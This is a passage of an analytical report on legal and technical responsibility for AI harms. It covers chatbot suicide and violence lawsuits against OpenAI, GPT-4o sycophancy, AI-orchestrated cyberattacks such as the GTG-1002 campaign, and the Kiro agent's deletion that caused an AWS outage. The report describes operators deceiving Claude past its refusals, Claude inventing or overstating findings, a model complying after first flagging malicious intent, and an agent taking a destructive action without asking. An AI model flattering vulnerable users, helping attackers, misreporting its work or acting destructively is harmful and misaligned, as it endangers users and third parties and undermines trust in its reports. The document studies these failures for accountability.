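This was a limited victory for Garcia. Conway's decision does not bind other courts, and because she was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. No jury considered those questions, because Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms.

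Conway's distinction between an app and its content is hard to apply to the Raine case. A missing age check is a feature of an app. A chatbot's tendency to agree with the user is also a feature that developers can strengthen or weaken, but it appears only in the content of the replies.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025 and denied that it had caused Adam's death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's claim that any harm resulted at least in part from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Orlins, in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, summarises the company's supporting points from a critical standpoint. OpenAI said that Adam was under 18, lacked the parental consent its terms of use required, and had used a pretext to get round the safety measures.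 It also said that ChatGPT had referred him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the company proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI would struggle to meet that standard. It had written instructions for conversations about suicide and used software to detect them, so it evidently expected them. Teenagers commonly ignore age limits, and users had been inventing pretexts to get past chatbots' refusals since ChatGPT's release. The *New York Times* reported on Adam's chats in August 2025 and found that ChatGPT itself had given him the idea for his pretext.

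Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what a company pays. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California's Supreme Court allowed juries in product liability cases to divide responsibility between a manufacturer and a careless user. OpenAI could therefore lose on liability and still persuade a jury to assign part of the fault to Adam. Families have some reason to worry about this, because in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, some mock jurors who could not assign fault to an AI system shifted its share to the victim or the user.

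The terms of use are a weak defense against a lawsuit by a teenager's family. California's Family Code allows minors to cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can do so. OpenAI can still cite the terms as evidence that it told users not to do what Adam did, but a rule that a company does little to enforce is poor evidence that it expected users to obey.

OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger because it bears directly on causation. If he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, its design was not a but-for cause of his death. But negligence law generally holds defendants responsible for the harm they cause even when a less vulnerable person would not have been hurt, and the Raines mainly allege that OpenAI knew its design would endanger vulnerable people.

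OpenAI also invoked Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Websites rely on it when people sue over users' posts. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that it does not help OpenAI, because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. A defendant could argue that the model assembles its answers from other people's text and the user's own prompts, though that seems a poor description of a reply composed for one teenager. No appeals court had settled the question when Calo commented.

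The dispute over misuse is largely about what was normal. OpenAI compares Adam with a user who follows the terms of use, which makes his conduct look abnormal. The Raines compare ChatGPT's replies with how it handles copyright requests, or with what a trusted adult would have said, which makes the replies look abnormal. Each comparison makes a different party look like the cause of Adam's death, as in the pen experiment described by Halpern and Hitchcock.

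### Why nobody sues the model

These plaintiffs have sued the companies and people who made GPT-4o or put it to use, not the model itself. A model is not a legal person, so it cannot own money, hire a lawyer or obey a court order. In product liability law, it is the thing whose properties are in dispute, as a faulty brake or a badly designed ladder would be.

After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after travelling. When he claimed the money, Air Canada refused and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a remarkable submission. Christopher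 Rivers, who decided the case, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered it to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts and concerned a customer-service error, but its reasoning makes it hard for a company to argue that it is not responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

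California wrote a similar principle into law with Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The Act does not make companies automatically liable. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may still argue that other people were at fault, including the user, as OpenAI does in *Raine*.

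The rule also does not prevent anyone from examining the model. To prove a design defect, a family's lawyers need evidence of how the model tends to behave, how its developer trained it and what the developer's tests found. Suing the company can therefore bring out more evidence about the model than publicly blaming the model alone.

### The same conduct as an alignment failure

GPT-4o agreed with its users so readily partly because of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which software scores a model's replies and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These include agreeable replies if human raters prefer them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct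 one.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, OpenAI's second post on the episode, explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

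The Raines quote the first of these posts as an admission that GPT-4o was "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is weaker evidence for their case than it appears, because OpenAI was describing the update of 25 April, two weeks after Adam died. The posts show how training can produce excessive agreement and that OpenAI's checks could miss it, but not how strong the tendency was in the version Adam used.

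In *Helping People When They Need It Most*, a post published on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer. The Raines cite OpenAI's own test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent single messages, but only 73.5 per cent in a later test that used longer conversations. OpenAI had also made the later test more difficult in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

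Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote in a post on X in the summer of 2025 that a chatbot that feeds users' delusions is misaligned however much good it does for other users. He compared it to a person who knowingly drove someone to death, who would be a bad person whatever else they did. He admitted he was guessing that the chatbots acted knowingly, because nobody understands the models well enough to be sure. Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), told the *Guardian* that Adam's case involved behaviour that ChatGPT's creators had not intended. He saw it as an early form of a problem that would be catastrophic in a more intelligent system.

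Other explanations fit some of the same facts. The model may have lacked the ability to connect warning signs scattered over months of conversation. It may also have been following instructions, if OpenAI told it never to leave a conversation about suicide. Instructions are a much weaker explanation for why it encouraged Adam to hide his plans, because by the family's account they also told the model not to encourage self-harm. The 377 flagged messages do not show whether the model recognised the danger, because separate moderation software flagged them, but they are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known.

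Yudkowsky's critics can also point out that OpenAI corrected the April update within days, which suggests that developers can find and repair this kind of fault. But OpenAI acted only after millions of people had received the update, so the episode is weak evidence that developers can find such faults before release.

The Raines say that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", while Soares says that its creators did not intend what it did. They may both be right. OpenAI chose ChatGPT's memory, friendly manner, instructions and training rewards, but the Raines do not claim that anyone there wanted it to encourage a suicide. Deliberate choices that led to an unwanted result would fit what Shah and colleagues call specification gaming. Plaintiffs have good reason to stress that the choices were deliberate, because California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's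 safety.

The language of design defects is better suited to showing who made a decision, what they knew and what else they could have done. But a court rules on one product and one injury, so the same replies would probably never have reached a judge if the user had ignored them. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app in February 2026 and has said in response to the Wan suit that the model is no longer available. Withdrawing it protects users from that model but does not show whether later models learned the same tendency in a less obvious form.

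Calling the model "misaligned" draws attention to the possibility that any developer that rewards models for pleasing people could get a similar result. But that description leaves out the week of testing and the missing check for sycophancy, and it gives a grieving family no basis for recovering damages. To explain Adam's death, an investigator would need both the model's training history and the record of decisions at OpenAI.

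### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

The misuse defence changes when the person who died was not the user, because that person broke no terms of use. The company can then argue that the user's crime, rather than the chatbot, caused the death.

On 5 August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. Both allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including that his mother was spying on him. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, a press release from Hagens Berman, the law firm representing his estate, lists ChatGPT's "sycophancy" as one of the causes. The term comes from research on model training and is now part of a legal claim about a defective product.

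In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to stop the federal case, allowing it to continue alongside the state one. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he noted the cases might depend on different questions of causation, since a design that led Soelberg to suicide had not necessarily led him to kill someone else. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused either death.

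Relatives of people killed or injured in an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have also sued. One of them, Vandana Joshi, alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect the suspect's remarks or was not designed to recognise the threat. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the suspect planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also argued that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their suits, and on 25 November OpenAI was again asking the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

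The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge case have more evidence of what OpenAI knew beforehand. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the British Columbia town on 10 February 2026, six of them at a school. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

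By November there were 41 suits, including claims by the provincial government and the school district. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss them all, arguing that conversations with a chatbot are protected speech and that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a tangible product. It added that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages had mentioned the school. One plaintiff had relied on California's requirement that psychotherapists protect people whom a patient threatens, and OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. A court could accept that reply and still find that a company that reviews a specific threat owes some duty of care. This part of the case concerns what OpenAI's staff did after they read the attacker's messages, and reveals little about the model's alignment. It would be much the same if the attacker had written the messages to a human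 pen pal through an ordinary messaging service.

The evidence is weaker in another suit, in which James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife, Cheryl, plan to kill him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025, but Hindustan Times reports that they dropped the case the following April for lack of evidence. His lawyers may therefore have to prove both what she did and what ChatGPT contributed to it.

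Courts can also act before anyone dies. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended. The order did not require the judge to decide whether the man, the company or the model was the main cause.

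### The cases at the end of 2026

Seven more families and users sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions. By the following February, a San Francisco court had coordinated twelve similar cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), included *Raine* and paused the cases until a trial judge took over. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss.

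More suits followed in October 2026. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, allege that over three months ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his family says he had no history of mental illness and had used the chatbot only occasionally for nearly three years. If the evidence supports that account, OpenAI would find it harder to blame a prior condition. He died in April 2026, after OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from the consumer app, so his case may show whether similar allegations can succeed against a later model. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege in separate suits that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The Wan family sued later that month.

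On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse OpenAI of encouraging users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*, they want financial penalties and a ban on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can guarantee that the models respect human values. The proposed ban addresses alignment much more directly than the remedies in *Raine*, which centre on safeguards for children and other vulnerable users. A court would also find it difficult to supervise, since researchers have no accepted way to guarantee a model's values.

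On 12 November four non-profit organisations sued OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI division under California's unfair competition law, which protects consumers. They want a court to stop the most dangerous development until the companies can control the resulting systems. Mediafax's *Google, OpenAI și alte trei companii AI, date în judecată* reports that their evidence includes incidents in which AI agents allegedly broke into private systems and government databases. The court had not ruled on their request when the Mediafax report appeared.

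At the start of December, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). No jury appears to have reached a verdict in *Raine* or any related case by then, and press reports gave no firm trial date for *Raine*. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had set a hearing for 17 December on whether to move the case to Canada and whether to unseal court records. OpenAI wants the attacker's full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that its release could harm a Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district say this would hide more than 4,000 pages of messages, and have proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts.

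## AI-run cyberattacks attributed to states and criminals

The families in the chatbot cases want courts to hold the company that designed the product responsible, rather than the user. Investigators of cyberattacks, by contrast, usually try to identify the user, and their reports name a government, a criminal group or a person as the cause, even when an AI model carried out most of the attack.

### How investigators attribute an intrusion

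Threat-intelligence teams study hackers to recognise and block them. They attribute an intrusion by comparing its traces with those of earlier ones. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the main kinds of evidence. Investigators compare tradecraft, which is the habits that recur across an attacker's operations, and infrastructure, which is the servers, domains and addresses behind the attack. They also examine any malware, infer the attacker's aims from the choice of victims, and consult outside sources such as other security firms.

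Attackers can plant evidence that points to someone else. In February 2018, malware disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and part of its code seemed to come from North Korean hackers. The security firm Kaspersky showed that someone had forged this link, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Analysts therefore state how confident they are in their conclusions. In the American guide, high confidence means the evidence is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points to one conclusion, but large gaps remain. Private companies use the same terms without necessarily adopting these definitions, so outsiders cannot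 judge a company's "high confidence" unless they see the evidence.

Security teams usually label a cluster of activity before they know who is behind it, and each firm has its own labels. The hackers Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard are also known as BlueBravo, APT29 and Cozy Bear (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Western agencies attribute their work to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic numbers its own cases as GTGs, or Generative Threat Groups, its term for actors it has observed abusing AI (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

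An AI developer can read what a hacker asked its model to do, which a security firm investigating the victim's network normally cannot. But the developer sees only how its own model was used, and AI is making some older clues less useful. Anthropic warned in the same report that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone hackers can now run campaigns that recently required a skilled team. Hackers also steal customers' API keys, the codes that give a program access to a model, so that their activity appears to come from the keys' owners.

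The American guide allows an attack to be attributed to a place of origin, a device or online persona, or the person or organisation that directed it. It has no category for a model that chose its own steps. This is for practical reasons, since governments can prosecute or sanction people, companies can ban their accounts, and defenders who know an attacker's interests can guess the next victims. Investigators have also always treated software as the attacker's tool.

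The way Anthropic divides its work also makes it more likely to blame a human. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) makes clear that the team producing these reports exists to investigate misuse, so it starts by looking for someone who is abusing the model. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face had no human attacker, so it would not fit a GTG number, the label Anthropic gives to threat groups.

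### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. On 13 November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

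The operators had built a framework in which Claude divided an attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other instances of itself. The framework relied mainly on open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, but the operators misled it about the purpose of the work.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
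|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and looked for weaknesses | Very little |
| Breaking in | Wrote and tested code to exploit a weakness | Approved the move to an actual attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
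| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In the announcement accompanying the full report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes. On these figures, people contributed at most about a seventh of the working time. Working time is a poor measure of their causal importance, since by Anthropic's account the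 attacks went ahead only after they gave approval.

Claude also misled the operators, often by overstating its findings and occasionally by inventing results. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and Anthropic described this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

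Anthropic's announcement originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had cited the speed as proof that the model was working autonomously. The corrected speed is still too fast for a person typing, but ordinary scripts can also send several requests a second, so speed alone does not show how many decisions Claude was making.

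### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind GTG-1002 but published no evidence. The report describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group that chose targets of intelligence value. This description fits a state, but the company's later warning about sophistication applies here too. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". The change may only be loose phrasing, but readers can't tell because the evidence remains private.

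Security researchers complained mostly that Anthropic's report gave them nothing to check. Kostas T, a security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, such as addresses and file signatures, which defenders use to search their networks for the same attacker. He also found no hint of how Anthropic had attributed the attack. Kevin Beaumont, another security specialist, thought the practical effect on defenders should be about zero because existing systems would probably detect open-source tools, according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*.

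Others thought Anthropic had probably exaggerated Claude's role and played down that of people, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get more cooperation from these models than anyone else could. The article *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that a few successes in dozens of attempts hardly demonstrate a dangerous new capability.

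These objections to Anthropic's percentages are fair, though a low success rate is weak evidence about autonomy because human hackers also fail often. None of the objections makes the human operators less responsible. If Claude did only half of the work, the case for calling the campaign misuse would be stronger, but it would still be unclear why a model trained to refuse did that half.

The Chinese embassy in Washington told reporters that China was not involved. One would expect a denial from either a guilty or an innocent government, so it is little help without published evidence to compare it with.

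American legislators accepted the attribution to China but drew different lessons from the campaign. Senator Chris Murphy treated it mainly as a warning about AI, writing on X that the technology would destroy the country unless regulation immediately became a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that companies seeking favourable regulation were manipulating him with dubious studies. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, stressed that a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system to carry out nearly all of an operation, and asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Both politicians saw a problem with AI even though they blamed China, but neither asked in their first public statements whether the campaign showed something wrong with how Claude had learned to behave.

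### Whether the pattern held in 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic addressed some of the earlier criticism by including indicators of compromise and giving more detail on how it had reached its attributions. According to Martin, security experts largely welcomed the report.

One case, GTG-20006, involved espionage against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers stole designs from drone manufacturers and took over Ukrainian officials' WhatsApp accounts. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went unnoticed. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic based its attribution on a Russian-speaking operator, the group's methods and its choice of victims, and called this "consistent with" public reports on Midnight Blizzard. The group's hotel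 Wi-Fi attacks also matched a method that Microsoft had described in July, so outsiders could check at least part of the account. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the claim, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Пов'язана з РФ хакерська група використовувала Claude для кібератак проти України*.

Reuters kept the hedge, but when The Straits Times ran the story as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, an AI-generated summary above it named Midnight Blizzard, without qualification, as the group that had used Claude.

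Criminals worked in much the same way. Anthropic linked several break-ins to suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. Some affiliates ran their attacks with API keys they had stolen from victims.

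GTG-10007 shows how hard it has become to tell state attackers from others. Its Chinese-speaking operators scouted foreign government networks and collected material that matched state intelligence priorities, which would once have suggested an intelligence agency. Two of them were undergraduates in Hunan province, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The victims of attacks carried out by hand, rather than through automated workflows, were all in China. In its description, Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not name a government sponsor.

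In November 2026 Google reported an attack in which no person intervened at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system used, which Google's analysts named exploit_agent. The system compared widely used software before and after security updates, inferred which weakness each update fixed, then wrote and ran code to exploit that weakness on systems that had not yet installed the update. Google believed this was the first attack that AI had run from end to end, although Sysdig had earlier made a similar claim about the JadePuffer ransomware operation.

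Google still attributed the attack to people. It relied on Russian-language comments in the code, including a note on where to enter API keys, and named no group or state. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* cautions that such comments are not reliable proof of where an operator comes from. It adds that Google's published data do not show how many of the targeted French websites the system breached. A human attribution is reasonable because somebody must have built and started exploit_agent, but "Russian-speaking" is a very vague description of that person, and the comments would be easy to fake.

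### The case for calling it misuse only

The GTG-1002 campaign was plainly misuse. It is less clear whether a model that obeys a malicious user is also misaligned, since it is aligned with the user but not with the developer, whose rules it breaks.

People who see this only as misuse can point out that the operators set the goal, chose the victims, approved each escalation and decided what to steal. Anthropic reported no sign that Claude had its own purpose for the stolen data or attacked an organisation the operators had not selected. The same actions would have been legitimate and useful if the targets had hired the operators to test their security.

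According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances of Claude that carried them out also did not have the wider malicious context. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, that would make the harm a mistake rather than misalignment, as when a locksmith opens a door for a convincing impostor.

Another argument is that a model trained to refuse every task that resembles hacking would be useless to the people who defend networks, so the better remedy is for developers to verify users, watch for suspicious patterns across accounts and ban offenders. Shah and colleagues likewise list training against such deceptions as a defence against misuse, but that does not settle what caused the model's behaviour.

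### The case for a failure of alignment or safeguards

Anthropic did not intend Claude to break into government agencies and had trained it not to. If Claude went ahead because its training had left it too likely to accept an unverified claim of authority, the attack also involved misalignment, even though a person exploited that weakness.

Research on jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, offers some support. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, traced them to two weaknesses in training. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse harmful requests, and its safety training may not cover every situation in which it is capable of acting. Both weaknesses remain in the model after a company bans the attacker.

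It is also unclear how much Claude knew. Anthropic described tasks that seemed harmless in isolation, but it also said Claude coordinated them, kept track of campaigns over several days, sorted stolen material by intelligence value and documented the whole attack. A security tester has little reason to sort a client's data by intelligence value. If one instance of Claude saw all of this, the comparison with a deceived locksmith is weaker, because Claude would be like a locksmith who also helped catalogue the stolen jewellery. If the framework separated the tasks so that no instance saw the whole attack, the comparison holds up fairly well.

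Another hacker's conversations with Claude suggest that AI systems are not always unaware that they may be helping an attacker. Gambit Security, an Israeli firm, studied the conversations of the intruder who attacked Mexican government agencies. It found that Claude at first warned the intruder about apparent malicious intent but later complied, Bloomberg reported in February 2026. Claude had therefore recognised that the intruder might be malicious, but this does not prove that it knowingly helped a criminal, because a new explanation from the intruder may have reassured it.

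A failure of safeguards is easier to establish than misalignment. Safeguards include the model's training and the software and staff that monitor how customers use it. They exposed GTG-1002, but only after the operators had broken into several organisations. Anthropic then banned the accounts, extended its detection and improved its classifiers, which are programs that flag suspicious use. It did not report retraining Claude. Better detection made sense whether the model had been deceived or had been too willing to help, so Anthropic could act without deciding which.

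The invented findings need a separate explanation because they served neither Anthropic nor the attackers. Claude may have made errors, as language models often do. Or training may have taught it to report success regardless of the result, which would be a form of specification gaming. An engineer could investigate this by giving Claude harmless tasks of equal difficulty and counting how often it exaggerates. A rate similar to that in the attack would suggest a general fault unrelated to the attackers' deception. Inventing findings hindered a crime in this case, but it could also mislead a hospital or a bank.

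### What would separate the explanations

After identifying the operators, an investigator would still need to determine what kind of failure this was. That would require knowing what information Claude had at each step and how it behaves when that information changes.

| Test | Result that favours misuse alone | Result that suggests misalignment as well |
|---|---|---|
| Read the complete logs | Every task looked legitimate from the information available | Claude noted signs of a crime and continued |
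| Repeat the tasks in a simulation with their true purpose stated | It refuses | It complies |
| Add clues to the true purpose one at a time | It stops about when a careful professional would | It continues well beyond that point |
| Compare its actions with the operators' instructions | It stayed within the limits they set | It attacked other targets or took data nobody had asked for |

In repeated simulations, Claude might refuse when told the truth yet ignore clues that would have alarmed any professional. That would suggest a narrower fault than a willingness to help criminals. Simulations may also make Claude look safer than it is if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves more cautiously than it would in a real network. Investigators would therefore also need the original logs.

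Anthropic holds the logs of GTG-1002 and could run all four tests, but its public reports on the campaign contain no such results. The evidence may be harder to collect for exploit_agent, which, according to Otto, combined leading commercial models with others that the attackers ran on their own machines. No developer has a record of what those local models did, and the attackers could have removed any training to refuse.

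## Agent failures explained as user error

The hackers who directed Claude at other people's networks meant to cause harm, but when an agent damages its own user's systems, usually nobody meant to. Explanations of these failures focus on the permissions that people gave the agent. Amazon gave such an explanation in February 2026, after reports that its own coding agent had caused an outage in its cloud division.

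### The Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to Cost Explorer for 13 hours in one region of mainland China. Customers use Cost Explorer to track their AWS spending. The Financial Times reported the following February, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make changes. Engadget's summary of that report, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, says Kiro determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" (the systems it was working on). Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said that engineers had let the AI resolve a problem "without intervention".

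Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfigured control was a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
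| An AI tool was involved | Yes, Kiro | Yes, by "coincidence" | Agreed |
| The engineer's permissions were too broad | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | Yes | Neither confirmed nor denied in its public statement | Unconfirmed |
| Length of the outage | 13 hours | "Brief" | Disputed |
| AI tools caused a second outage | Yes | No second event affected AWS | Disputed |
| Main cause | Kiro acted without supervision | A misconfigured role | Disputed |

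Amazon's replies about the second outage are confusing. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that something had happened. Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event affected only some other part of Amazon.

### Whether any tool could have done it

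Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or through manual action. This is a good argument about the permission, because an ordinary script or a careless engineer could have deleted the environment using the same role. A narrower role would have stopped Kiro as well, so the permission was a but-for cause of the outage.

However, the argument is about what another tool could have done, while the but-for test depends on what would have happened that day if Kiro had acted differently. If the Financial Times' sources are right, a smaller repair or a question to the engineer would have kept Cost Explorer running even with the faulty role, so Kiro's choice was also a but-for cause. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* makes the same objection, that a person could have made this error but in this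 case no person did.

To show that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and Kiro make the same choice. Suppose 100 engineers faced the same fault with the same permissions, and 30 of them deleted the environment. If Kiro also deleted it in 30 of 100 trials, it would be no more dangerous than an engineer. If only one engineer deleted it, Kiro would be 30 times as likely to do so, and its involvement would be hard to call a coincidence. According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon gave no figures, and a lack of evidence means little unless someone has measured how often each makes mistakes.

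Even if Kiro chose the deletion, the choice may have been sensible given the information it had. Engineers routinely delete and rebuild test environments. If Kiro had information that this one was disposable, the outage would be what Shah and colleagues call a mistake rather than misalignment. The choice would be more worrying if Kiro had information that customers were using the environment, or had been instructed to ask first. Only the log and repeated trials could distinguish these possibilities, and Amazon's explanation gave no reason to check the log or run the trials.

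"User error" also leaves open who made the error, which may have been the engineer who let Kiro work alone or whoever configured the role. According to Gizmodo, Kiro normally needed two people to approve its changes, but it could act here because it had the engineer's permissions. Letting an agent inherit a person's permissions is a decision about how to deploy it. Amazon also wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. An engineer who followed that policy and took the blame would be something like a moral crumple zone.

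Amazon attributed the fault to the engineer rather than to Kiro. This did not shift responsibility to another company, because Amazon built Kiro, sold it to customers, ran the servers and employed the engineer.

### The repair, and a second round of outages

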